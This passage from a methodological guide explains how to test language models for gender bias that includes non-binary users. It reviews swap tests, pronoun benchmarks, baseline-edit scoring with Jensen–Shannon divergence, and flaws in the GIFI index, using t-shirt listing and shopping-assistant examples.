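Young and Matthews then changed only the gender word and kept the name, so that "Keisha, 59-year-old female" became "Keisha, 59-year-old male". The ratio fell to 1.57 for DeepSeek and to 1.00 for Gemini, meaning that for Gemini neither gender fared worse overall. A test that changed only the gender word would have found the bias against women in DeepSeek but missed it in Gemini.

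This is fairly good evidence that testers can't treat names and gender words as interchangeable, but the exact ratios are less certain. The two Gemini tests ran through different hosting services. DeepSeek also had a ratio of 1.25 after the researchers removed both name and gender and kept only the age, although the two versions should then have been practically identical. Some of the 1.57 may therefore have nothing to do with the gender word.

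The finding matters for any test that adds non-binary people. If the men's and women's versions use names but the non-binary version uses a statement such as "I'm non-binary", a difference in results might come from the kind of cue rather than the gender.

### Patients whose gender the researchers could not swap

Some patients didn't fit the hospital test. Changing "female" to "male" in the record of someone with a pregnancy complication produces a patient hospitals are unlikely to see. Young and Matthews removed 4,577 obstetric cases before they drew their sample. They wrote 9,368 summaries from the remaining records but didn't swap 22 of them, because the complaint concerned pregnancy or the testicles, ovaries, prostate or cervix, which left 9,346 pairs.

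The exclusions were sensible for this comparison, and 22 cases are too few to affect the results. But the exclusions show that the swap was partly about the patient's sex. A prostate complaint is incompatible with "female" only if the word describes the patient's body. A transgender woman can have a prostate problem, and a non-binary person can have an ovarian cyst. The hospital data recorded every patient as female or male in a field called "gender", which was used for both sex and gender.

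This complicates the addition of a non-binary version. "Female" gives a model a gender and a good guess about anatomy, while "non-binary" gives it a gender and no information about anatomy. With abdominal pain, that information can matter: a doctor who sees a 28-year-old woman will consider an ectopic pregnancy, which is an emergency. If a model rated the non-binary version as less urgent, it might be treating non-binary patients worse, or it might simply lack a relevant fact. A tester could separate the two explanations by giving the relevant anatomy in every version. (The same example shows that a change of rating between "female" and "male" isn't always a mistake. Abdominal pain was one of the eight types of complaint in the test.)

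Young and Matthews acknowledge that their test differs greatly from a real emergency department. A triage nurse can see how a patient looks, whether they can walk and how hard they are breathing, and may also have a report from the ambulance crew, but the models had none of this information. The researchers also deliberately overrepresented the most urgent category, which made up 16.8% of the sample compared with 5.9% of cases in the hospital's records. They therefore describe their results as a controlled measurement of the models, not an estimate of what would happen to patients.

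That is a reasonable way to run an audit, and it weakens the case for holding non-binary inputs to a stricter standard of realism. The hospital summaries already contained invented names in a format the researchers had designed. Writing "non-binary" in the gender field of some summaries would have been a further departure from the records, though arguably a small one, since non-binary people go to emergency departments too.

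### Can gender change while everything else stays the same?

A more basic objection to swap tests applies even when there are only two genders. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticise causal models that treat sex as a separate variable that affects other things, such as a person's job or clothes. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society. If so, an analyst can't change only a person's sex in the model, because some of the other variables are part of what sex is.

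A t-shirt counts as a women's t-shirt mostly because of its cut, its sizing and where the shop displays it. If the tester changes the label to "men's" but keeps the narrow waist, the short sleeves and the women's size 10, the new listing may just describe a women's t-shirt with the wrong label.

Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). To decide whether a statement such as "she would have got the loan if she had been a man" is true, one needs to know what being a man involves and what else would have been different. They argue that people who use such statements to assess fairness often do not specify either, and that social categories such as gender and race may not allow the manipulation the method requires.

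Both papers are persuasive on claims about people, but much less so on claims about what a model does with a piece of text. The tester knows exactly which words differ between the two inputs and can run the model on both as many times as necessary. Whether the model wrote "flattering" more often when the listing contained "women's" does not depend on which theory of gender is right.

The reply works only if testers describe their results in the same modest terms. Young and Matthews present their design as an application of Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness, but they kept all the clinical details fixed instead of recomputing those that gender influences. They also based their exclusions on the patient's complaint, so an oestrogen prescription could have remained in a summary after "female" became "male". The test can show that DeepSeek responds to the name and gender in a summary,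 which a hospital would want to know before using the model, but it can't show how a particular woman would have been treated if she had been a man.

A swap can also create an odd combination of details, and the model may react to that. "Keisha, 59-year-old male" separates the effect of the gender word from the effect of the name, but few men are called Keisha, so some of the model's response may be to the mismatch. Changing the name too makes the patient more believable, but then the tester can't tell which change mattered. Non-binary versions have a similar problem, because models have seen far fewer patient summaries or shopping requests with the word "non-binary" than with words for men or women. A different output might reflect a stereotype about non-binary people or a reaction to an unusual word in that position.

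## Building test inputs beyond two categories

A description generator and a shopping assistant can handle the same t-shirt, but they receive gender in different places, so they need different test inputs. The same four steps work for both:

1. List every gender cue that the deployed system receives. Logged requests are the best source, because the screen that a seller or shopper sees may leave out things that reach the model, such as the category path or a saved memory.
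2. Write down the values each cue can take, including blank. Every value that a real seller or shopper could submit today becomes a test arm, meaning one version of the input.
3. Add arms for changes that the company is planning, such as a new "unisex" department or a pronoun setting in customer accounts.
4. Label each arm "current" or "planned", and report the two kinds separately.

The labels matter because the two kinds of result lead to different decisions. If a current arm performs badly, customers are already reading the output, whereas the company can still fix a problem in a planned arm before launch. An average over both describes neither situation, and a tester could shift it by adding more planned arms.

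### The t-shirt in a description generator

Suppose a seller lists a plain navy t-shirt in a two-department catalogue like eBay's. Each test version of the listing sets the title, category and department, since all three can indicate gender.

| Test arm | Title | Category | Department | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women's | Women's plain navy cotton t-shirt | Women > T-shirts | Women | Current |
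| Men's | Men's plain navy cotton t-shirt | Men > T-shirts | Men | Current |
| Unisex, title only | Unisex plain navy cotton t-shirt | Men > T-shirts, then Women > T-shirts | Men, then Women | Current |
| Unisex, all fields | Unisex plain navy cotton t-shirt | T-shirts | Unisex | Planned |
| Blank | Plain navy cotton t-shirt | T-shirts | (empty) | Planned |

The labels depend on the shop, so if a catalogue already accepts "unisex" or a blank department, the matching row is labelled "current". A men's medium and a women's medium are different sizes, but giving the same chest measurement in every version avoids this problem.

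Comparing the women's and men's versions isolates the effect of the label, as in the eBay study. The other comparisons answer questions that a two-way test can't:

- **Unisex and blank:** Both leave the wearer open, but only one says so. If "for men and women" appears in the unisex descriptions and not in the blank ones, the word "unisex" is setting it off.
- **Blank and each department:** If the blank descriptions read like the men's ones, the model's default t-shirt is a men's t-shirt.
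- **Unisex title and plain men's title, both in the men's department:** This shows whether the model follows the title or the department when they conflict.

### The t-shirt in a shopping assistant

To test the assistant, the tester varies the shopper but ends every prompt with the same request: "I need a plain navy t-shirt for work, under $30. What do you suggest?" The tester adds one sentence about the shopper before the request, or leaves it out.

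| Sentence before the request | Compare with | What the contrast isolates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (none) | Each version below | Whether mentioning gender or departments changes the answer at all |
| "My pronouns are they/them." | "My pronouns are she/her." and "My pronouns are he/him." | The effect of which pronouns the shopper uses |
| "I'm non-binary." | "I'm a woman." and "I'm a man." | The effect of which identity the shopper states |
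| "I buy clothes from both the men's and women's sections." | The same sentence with only one section | Whether the assistant searches where the shopper asked |

Testers can use all of these inputs now with any assistant that accepts free text. A version that takes "they/them" from an account setting is planned, but testers can't use it until that setting exists.

The non-binary versions need comparison sentences of the same form, because a difference from the bare request might come from mentioning pronouns at all.

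The cross-department sentence doesn't state a gender. The assistant fails if it shows only one section or insists on knowing whether the shopper is a man or a woman. To test whether it handles this request differently for non-binary shoppers, the tester can add a stated gender ("I'm non-binary, and I buy clothes from both...") and compare the response with the responses to the same sentence beginning "I'm a woman" and "I'm a man".

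In a shopping chat, the assistant addresses the shopper as "you", so it has few chances to use the wrong third-person pronoun. The tester can add a task that calls for a third-person pronoun: "I'm Sam Reed. Write a note telling the front desk that I'll collect my parcel after work." If the shopper has given their pronouns as "they/them" and the assistant writes that Sam will collect "his" parcel, it has misgendered them.

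### What each cue tells the model

**Stated identity.** Of these cues, only "I'm non-binary" gives the shopper's gender outright. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports that such statements are fairly rare in real conversations. The study conveyed a user's gender, race or age to seven models in six ways, including names, explicit statements and earlier chats, and found that highly explicit cues produced larger differences between groups. A test that uses only stated identity may therefore overstate the differences in a typical chat.

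**Singular "they"** is the most common pronoun choice among non-binary people. *I'm fully who I am* (Ovalle, Jaggers et al., 2023) cites a 2022 survey in which 76% of transgender and non-binary respondents favoured it. But *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) warns that nobody can infer a person's gender from their pronouns. Some non-binary people use "he" or "she", and some men and women use "they". Writers also use "they" for someone whose gender they don't know, so the word on its own is a weaker cue than a declaration such as "My pronouns are they/them".

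Neopronouns such as "xe" and "ze" are much less ambiguous than "they", but test inputs that use them measure a model's grammar as well as its respect for the user. Ovalle and colleagues found that when older models used "fae" as the subject of a sentence, they put "a" or "the" in front of it 43% of the time, as if it were a noun. This mistake is still bad for the user, but training on more examples might well fix it.

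**Names.** A unisex name does not indicate gender, so Weeber and colleagues relabelled their "non-binary" names as "unisex". *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) uses unisex names such as Riley and Quinn because, for at least some groups, there is no established list of non-binary names that also signal race.

A test input with no gender cue shows the model's default assumptions. It can't represent a non-binary person, because most people who don't mention their gender are men or women.

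Gender-neutral wording has the same limitation. Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, tested classifiers for abusive language on male, female and gender-neutral sentences (1,002 of each), and presented the neutral group as a way to recognise non-binary identities. To add neutral text to the training data, they used a program that would turn "she is an actress" into "they are an actor", which could describe anyone. The classifiers' bias on neutral sentences was closer to their bias on male sentences than on female ones. This finding applies to text with no gendered words, but a classifier could handle "they" well and still flag "I'm non-binary" as abuse, much as the toxicity model described earlier rated "Some people are gay" as toxic.

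The way a test indicates the user's gender can change its conclusion. In an example from Weeber and colleagues, a Gemma 3 model answered yes to a health question when given no information about the user. When the system prompt (the operator's background instructions) stated the user's gender, the answer was no for a woman, no for a man and yes for a non-binary person. When the user stated their gender instead, the answer was no for all three. A tester who used only one of these methods would have reported either a difference between genders or no difference.

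That is only one question, but *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) found the same instability across 14.8 million prompts. The study asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about whether men or women did better, by margins too large to be noise. A test with a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about 23% of the time. The paper recommends using several realistic cues and reporting each one separately. It compared only men and women, so nobody knows how often results for non-binary users would flip between cues, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more stable.

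### Why one "non-binary" arm isn't enough

Many non-binary people describe themselves with words other than "non-binary". Ovalle and colleagues collected gender labels from 289 profiles on the Nonbinary Wiki, a community-run reference site. About 34% of the people used "nonbinary", 21% "genderqueer" (another broad term for genders outside man and woman) and 9% "genderfluid". The profiles are of notable people, so these shares aren't representative, and "non-binary" was far more common in the Canadian census. Even so, a test arm that only says "I'm non-binary" leaves out the other labels people use.

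Models can respond quite differently depending on the gender term used. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) audited 16 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families using seven terms: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". It measured the probability each model assigned to a given sentence ending, rather than asking the models questions.

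One experiment used sentences that began by mentioning a sex characteristic, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and ended with one of the seven gender terms. Every model always gave its highest probability to "a man" or "a woman". For comparison, the researchers tried 47 unrelated nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". The largest T5 model gave all five other gender terms a lower probability than a typical unrelated noun. Mixtral, the larger of the two Mistral models, consistently did so for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit".

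Larger models also tied gender more closely to sex characteristics (a rank correlation of 0.89 with model size). This suggests that choosing a bigger model won't solve the problem by itself.

The other experiment was closer to a swap test. The researchers took 110 illnesses, 40 mental and 70 physical, and compared how probable each one was after two openings:

$$\text{LPR} = \log P(\text{illness} \mid \text{“The person who is nonbinary has”}) - \log P(\text{illness} \mid \text{“The person who is a man has”})$$

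A positive log probability ratio (LPR) means that the model assigns the illness a higher probability for a nonbinary person than for a man. In the largest model of each family, the ratios for "nonbinary" were higher for mental illnesses than for physical ones. Results for the other terms varied by model. Mixtral's ratios were statistically significantly higher for mental illnesses for all five terms, but the largest Llama model's were significantly higher only for "transgender" and "nonbinary".

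The illness result is more convincing than the comparison with "windscreen". A rare word such as "genderqueer" will get a low probability almost anywhere, which could explain part of the "windscreen" result. The illness experiment keeps the ending the same and changes only the gender term. Neither experiment shows what a current chatbot would tell a user, since most of the models tested are small or old, and continuing a sentence is a different task from giving advice.

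Testers should use several identity terms and report the results for each separately, at least until those results prove similar. If there is only room for one term, the report should label its results "the version that said 'non-binary'" and not "non-binary users".

### Tests of declared pronouns

Two datasets from 2023 established a method for testing pronouns beyond "he" and "she". Hossain and colleagues wrote short template texts that state a person's pronouns and leave a gap for the model to fill. They combined these templates with 11 sets of pronouns, five grammatical forms and 500 first names to produce 3.8 million test items. The models filled the gap correctly 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. Random guessing among the 11 pronouns would have scored about 9%.

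The other dataset, TANGO, by Ovalle and colleagues, tests pronouns and gender identity separately. One part contains 2,880 prompts that introduce someone with one of six sets of pronouns, so that a tester can check whether the model's continuation uses the same set. The other part contains 1,422,720 prompts that state someone's gender identity, made by combining 52 gender labels, 18 ways of disclosing them and 1,520 names. In the pronoun part, ChatGPT's continuations matched the prompt's pronouns in 96% of cases for "he" or "she", 95% for "they" and 74% for neopronouns, far better than the other models of the time.

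*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced MISGENDERED+, an updated version of the first of these datasets, and used it to test five newer models. The table gives the averages for each group of pronouns. For the last column, the prompt also included worked examples.

| Model | He and she | They | Eight neopronouns | Neopronouns, with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
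| 2023 models (average) | 76% | 34% | 8% | up to 65% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 92% | 99% | 98% | over 99% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 94% | 74% | 94% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 89% | 64% | 62% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 24% | 31% | 89% |

By mid-2025, the best models could use almost any declared pronoun, while a cheaper model such as Qwen-Turbo still got "they" wrong about a third of the time. A shop that wants to save money on millions of descriptions may well choose a cheaper model, so the best models' scores aren't much reassurance.

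DeepSeek probably misinterpreted the task, since it got "he" wrong four times out of five, and its score for "they" rose from 24% to 99.7% when the prompt included examples. Tang and colleagues suggest instead that its training data contained less English. Testing "he" and "she" as well exposed this problem, whereas a test with only non-binary pronouns would have made DeepSeek look uniquely bad at them.

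MISGENDERED+ also includes 19,800 items that reverse the task. The model reads a sentence such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and says whether the person is most likely male, female or non-binary. Tang and colleagues count "non-binary" as the correct answer whenever the pronoun is a neopronoun, and GPT-4o chose it 99.9% of the time. When a woman's name appeared with "he", Claude chose "male" only 41.7% of the time.

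These scores are hard to treat as accuracy, because pronouns don't settle a person's gender and the models couldn't answer "can't tell". "Non-binary" is a sensible guess for someone who uses "xe", but an assistant that always acted on that guess would be wrong about every woman who uses "xe". The task is better for testing which gender a model associates with each pronoun. A tester who reuses it should add "can't tell" as a fourth answer and not score any answer as correct.

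### Pronouns in longer texts

Filling in a missing pronoun right after someone's pronouns are declared is one of the easiest pronoun tasks. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to ordinary use, in which a model rewrites a whole message about someone. One hundred native English speakers wrote its 640 texts, which average 66 words. Each text refers to its main character by a name, job, title or family term, and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun.

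In April 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn each text into journalism, and separately to make it funnier. They checked the pronouns with another language model and by hand. When the original used "he" or "she", the rewrite misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one. One text about a social worker used no pronouns, and Gemini's version called the person a "nice lady". For words with no strong stereotype, the models tended to use "he".

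The researchers' rule counts any added gendered pronoun as an error, even when a text mentions "Mrs. Thompson" without a pronoun and "she" is a fair reading of the title. One of their texts calls Mrs. Thompson "they", and changing that to "she" is a more serious error because it overrides what the writer wrote. Both kinds of error were most common with titles and family terms, so the overall rates probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are.

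Both studies tested GPT-4o, with very different results. It filled the gap correctly 98% of the time when a sentence gave someone's pronouns as "they/them", but it often replaced "they" in a longer text that didn't explain the pronoun. A tester who used only the gap-filling task would have missed this problem.

The rewriting task is the better template for a shop whose tool works from a seller's notes. A realistic input would be "My housemate wore this t-shirt twice before they moved out", with other versions that use "he", "she" or no pronoun. If the input uses "they" or no pronoun and the description says that the previous owner wore "her" shirt twice, the model has added a gender that the notes didn't give.

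ProText doesn't include neopronouns because none of its writers used them. Eight people who do use them read the texts and confirmed that a tester could add neopronouns by search and replace. That works for "xe" and "ze" as long as the tester also fixes the verbs ("they were" becomes "xe was").

### Whether ready-made swap tests include non-binary people

Two recent frameworks automate much of the swap test, but neither shows a non-binary example, so testers may still have to build those inputs themselves.

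*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) describes CAFFE, which generates pairs of prompts from a list of stereotypes. Each entry has a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group. Testers can extend or replace the list, which comes from CrowS-Pairs, an older collection of 1,508 sentence pairs.

*SCOPE* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) is a ready-made dataset of 120,640 such pairs from the same collection. It reports 238 different group labels under gender, but these come from only 262 sentence pairs, so many are probably narrower descriptions of men and women, such as "female drivers". The paper doesn't list the labels or mention non-binary people, and its one printed gender example compares men with women. The dataset is public, so a tester can search it for "non-binary" before relying on it.

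Adding a non-binary group to either one is possible but slightly awkward. Both store two groups per test, so comparing women, men and non-binary people takes three separate tests. CAFFE is also designed for pairs in which one group is advantaged, and it isn't obvious which group that would be for women and non-binary people.

CAFFE's format for recording a test is still worth borrowing. It has fields for the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the prompts themselves, the model's settings and the result that counts as a pass. The t-shirt tests would need only two more fields, one for the gender cue and one for whether the arm is current or planned.

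The prompts are harder to reuse. A typical SCOPE question is about how "ease of employment" affects women. Replacing "women" with "non-binary people" would test the model's statements about them as a group. That is reasonable to study, but a shop also needs to know what happens when a non-binary customer asks for a t-shirt.

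## Scoring the results

A language model's output varies even with changes of wording that shouldn't matter. If a tester changes "women's" to "men's" in a listing and the description changes too, the gender cue may not be the reason, so the tester needs to know how much the output varies after any small edit.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) used 919 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis. It left out questions in which gender matters clinically. Swapping the patient's gender changed a small DeepSeek model's answer 14.9% of the time, while rewording one sentence without changing the gender did so 14.1% of the time. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.272), so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

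A larger DeepSeek model changed its answer less often, 7.4% of the time after a gender swap and 6.0% after a rewording. This gap is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.038). But a tester who measured only the swap would attribute all 7.4 points to gender, about five times the 1.4 points left after subtracting the 6.0 points for rewording.

### Baseline edits and the paired test

The rewording is a baseline edit, which shows how much the output varies even when the meaning stays the same. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a patient's "somewhat intense ache" becomes a "fairly intense ache". This changes one token (a word or part of a word), as does the gender swap in that text.

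Matching the size of the baseline edit to the gender swap matters because models react more to bigger edits. In a test that asked a small Llama model whether patients could manage at home, rewording 5% of the tokens changed 6% of its answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. A baseline edit much heavier than the gender swap can therefore hide a real effect of gender, while a much lighter one can make ordinary noise look like bias.

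The comparison is paired, so each question serves as its own control:

1. Measure how far the output moves after the gender swap.
2. Measure how far it moves after the baseline edit to the same question.
3. Subtract the second distance from the first.
4. Test whether the average difference across all questions is above zero.

In symbols, with d for the distance between the outputs for two versions of question i:

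$$\Delta_i = d(\text{original}_i, \text{swapped}_i) - d(\text{original}_i, \text{reworded}_i)$$

Pairing helps because some questions are borderline for the model, and almost any edit to them will change its answer. Subtracting within each question removes much of that variation.

Rerunning the unchanged prompt is a weaker check than rewording it, because it measures how much the answers vary at random but not how they change with the wording. Yang and colleagues tried both checks on 100 patient descriptions, with two Llama models, three yes-or-no questions and four kinds of edit (two to gender and two to writing style). In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the prompt did, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was indistinguishable from that of rewording. The two checks used different statistics, which may account for some of the drop from 14 to 2.

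### Which measures to use

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes. It misses shifts that don't change the answer, such as a drop in a model's probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%.

Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the probabilities themselves, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For two sets of answer probabilities P and Q, with M as their average:

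$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. A drop in an answer's probability from 95% to 85% gives a JSD of about 0.02. In the researchers' simulations, JSD and a related measure detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed.

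JSD has no direction, so it can't show whether a swap helps or hurts one gender. The researchers recommend testing this with a regression that codes each swap as +1 (to female) or −1 (to male) and estimates how far the output moves with that code. The ratio that Young and Matthews reported for emergency patients is also directional.

The regression showed clear gender bias in how the models identified people's occupations. The researchers gave two Qwen models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked which job each person had. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the larger model's odds of answering "professor" by about 38% (a drop of 0.485 in log-odds). The effect was far too consistent to be chance. It rarely changed the answer, because the model usually gave one job a very high probability. Gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often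 than rewording did. Someone who sees only the chosen job would therefore seldom notice the bias, but it could matter more in a system that ranks people by the underlying probability.

One of the experiments included a non-binary group. It used 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, a benchmark that asks a model for yes-or-no decisions about people, and compared each group with a white 60-year-old man. In the larger Llama model, changing the man to a non-binary person raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.70, and changing him to a woman raised them by 0.33. Neither effect was distinguishable from the effect of rewording the scenarios. This doesn't show that the model treats non-binary people equally, because 70 scenarios may be too few to detect a real difference, and a rewording that accidentally changes the meaning makes any gender effect harder to detect.

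Yang and colleagues also checked that their method could detect an obvious effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", and the two Llama models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. Testers can run a similar check with little effort. If a model can't say which department a listing belongs to after the tester has changed it, the test is probably faulty.

### What the eBay classifier's 90% needs

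JSD requires the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers, so it suits questions such as "Which of these five shirts should I buy?" It doesn't suit product descriptions, which can be worded in countless ways. Some companies also don't reveal their models' probabilities, which rules out JSD for those models. For descriptions, the tester can still mask the gendered words, use Kelly and colleagues' classifier to guess the department from the remaining text, and add a baseline.

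The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it was not compared with a classifier for listings that differ in something other than gender. To make that comparison, a tester could rewrite "Women's plain navy cotton t-shirt" as "Women's basic navy cotton t-shirt", generate another 250 descriptions, and train the same kind of classifier to tell the two sets apart. An accuracy of 55% would make the 90% for gender strong evidence of a gender effect, while 88% would mean that most of the 90% could be the model's ordinary response to a changed word.

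The tester also has to mask "plain" and "basic" in the descriptions, just as Kelly and colleagues masked the gendered words.

With 50 products, the tester gets 50 pairs of accuracies and can run the paired test on them. The baseline is mainly needed to interpret the 90%. The word lists from the eBay study are informative without it, because rewording a title is unlikely to produce "toughest" for boys' jeans and "flattering" for girls'.

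### The Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index

In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) combine seven measures into one score. Their tests cover 11 pronoun groups: "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns (thon, e, ae, co, vi, xe, ey and ze). Each measure runs from 0 to 1, with 1 as the fairest, and the index is their unweighted average multiplied by 100.

| Measure | What the model does | What the score is based on |
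| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender diversity recognition | Continues a text that uses one group of pronouns | How evenly accurate its pronouns are across groups |
| Sentiment neutrality | Continues the same sentence with each group of pronouns | How little the positive or negative tone varies |
| Non-toxicity | Same task | How little the toxicity varies |
| Counterfactual fairness | Same task | Share of output pairs that stay broadly similar in meaning |
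| Stereotypical association | Continues sentences such as "My friend likes running" | How evenly it uses the different pronouns |
| Occupational fairness | Continues sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" | How evenly it uses the different pronouns |
| Performance equality | Solves the same maths problems with each group of pronouns | How evenly accurate it is across groups |

Shan and colleagues tested 22 models between July 2024 and May 2025. GPT-4o had the highest index, 73, followed by Claude 3 Haiku with 71 and DeepSeek-V3 with 70. Vicuna, a small open model, was last with 49. These models are now old, so the ranking is less useful than the patterns behind it.

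Most large models correctly continued texts about "he" and "she" more than 90% of the time, and the best did about as well with "they". Even the best models rarely exceeded 50% accuracy on "ae", "co", "ze" and "thon". When a prompt gave no pronoun, no model produced a neopronoun, and "they" was uncommon in sentences about jobs. Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" in 72% of those sentences, "he" in 26% and "they" in 2%. In maths, the stronger models were about equally accurate whichever pronoun the problem contained.

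These findings all come from results for individual pronouns. The scores that combine them are less reliable.

### A perfect score for 20% accuracy

The recognition score uses the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the 11 accuracies divided by their mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{CV}}, \qquad \text{CV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}$$

Compare two imaginary models:

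| | Accuracy on "he" and "she" | Accuracy on the other nine | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 95% | 60% | 66.4% | 13.5 points | 0.20 | 0.83 |

Model B is better for everyone. A person who uses "xe" gets the right pronoun three times as often from model B as from model A, but model A has the perfect score. The score reflects only consistency, although Shan and colleagues intended it to reflect accuracy too. Halving every accuracy halves both the mean and the standard deviation, so the CV stays the same.

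The performance score for maths uses the same formula, and its flaw shows in real results. Llama 2 scored 0.81 and Vicuna 0.65, although each solved only about 14% of the problems, too few to be useful to a customer. The non-toxicity score has a similar flaw, because a model that was equally abusive about everyone would score 1.00.

Reporting both the mean accuracy and the accuracy for the worst-served group avoids this. Model A would then score 20% on both, and model B would score 66% and 60%.

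### A score of 0.6 for using only "he" and "she"

The other weakness is in the stereotype score, which compares the pronouns a model produces with a perfectly even split:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(O_{mg} - \frac{1}{G}\right)^2$$

Here M is the number of prompts, G is the number of pronoun groups, and O is the share of the pronouns produced for prompt m that belong to group g. Suppose half the pronouns a model produces for every prompt are "he" and half are "she". With 11 groups, an even split would give each group 1/11, or about 0.09. The shares for "he" and "she" are each about 0.41 above that, and each squared difference adds about 0.167 to the total. The nine unused groups add about 0.008 each. The total is about 0.41, so the score is about 0.59.

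According to a footnote in the paper, this measure excludes "they" because models produce it so often. That leaves ten groups and a score of 0.60. Either way, a model that used no non-binary pronouns would have beaten 20 of the 22 models tested, including GPT-4o, which scored 0.37.

The target score of 1.00 is also odd, because to reach it a model would have to use "thon" as often as "she" for a friend who likes running, when nobody has mentioned the friend's pronouns. "They" is the sensible choice here, but it gets no credit under the footnote's rule.

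The published scores may not follow that rule. If "they" is excluded and no model produces neopronouns, a mix of "he" and "she" can score at most 0.60. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, scored 0.72, so the calculation probably included "they" or treated outputs without pronouns in some unstated way. The main text describes Phi-3 as fair on this measure, which is consistent with the formula, but the appendix describes its 0.72 as one of the highest levels of stereotyping.

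Because the index is an average of the scores, these problems affect it too. GPT-2, a model from 2019, got an index of 55, only four points below Llama 4. Its recognition score was half of Llama 4's (0.27 against 0.53) and it solved 2% of the maths problems, but its higher stereotype score (0.64 against 0.12) made up much of the difference.

The index also has no baseline for how much outputs differ when the pronoun stays the same. Shan and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes outputs fairly random, so two continuations of the same sentence could differ a lot. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro described a police officer's notes as "detailed and accurate" when the pronoun was "he", and as giving a "skewed and inaccurate picture" when it was "co". The researchers found many such differences but no consistent direction, which is roughly what random variation would produce. A low score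 for sentiment neutrality or counterfactual fairness may therefore mean only that a model's outputs vary.

### When two misgendering tests disagree

Even a single measure, such as how often a model misgenders people, can depend on how the tester takes it. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, compared two kinds of automatic test:

- **Probability test:** The tester puts each pronoun into the same gap in a sentence and checks which version the model considers most likely.
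- **Generation test:** The model continues a text about a person, and a program checks whether the first pronoun it writes is the right one.

The researchers converted three datasets so that each could be used with both methods. Two were the 2023 pronoun datasets described earlier, and the third, RUFF, introduces people by occupation instead of by name. They tested six open models with "he", "she", "they" and "xe". The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of instances overall and on 24.2% of those with "xe".

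Agreement on the other 80% is only weak reassurance, because two tests that both usually return "correct" will often agree by chance. On the dataset from Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between the two methods was close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun. On the dataset from Ovalle and colleagues, where the researchers had built the gap sentences from the models' own writing, it was moderate (0.40 to 0.76). This suggests that the artificial sentences cause some of the disagreement, since a model may never write anything like them. For a product that writes text, the generation test is more relevant.

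The generation test's first-pronoun rule also mis-scores some outputs. Two of the researchers read 2,400 outputs and found cases where the first pronoun was right but a later one was wrong. In others, the pronoun referred to another person, and in one output "them" referred to things.

They also found problems that counting pronouns would miss. After the statement "Elizabeth's pronouns are he/him/his", one model wrote that "Elizabeth is a girl". Llama 3.1 70B often repeated the names of people who use "xe" instead of using a pronoun, though it used the other pronouns readily. Another output used "xe" correctly for someone called Bralyn, but in a story about a school that taught there are only two genders. The models seem to have been versions without chat training, which tend to ramble. A shopping assistant would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the scoring rule would still miss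 them.

The parcel note from the shopping test shows how much depends on the rule. The shopper is Sam Reed, who has given "they/them" as their pronouns:

| The assistant writes | First-pronoun rule | GIFI's recognition accuracy | What a person would record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sam will collect their parcel." | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "Sam will collect his parcel." | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong pronoun |
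| "Sam will collect the parcel." | Correct | Wrong | No pronoun |
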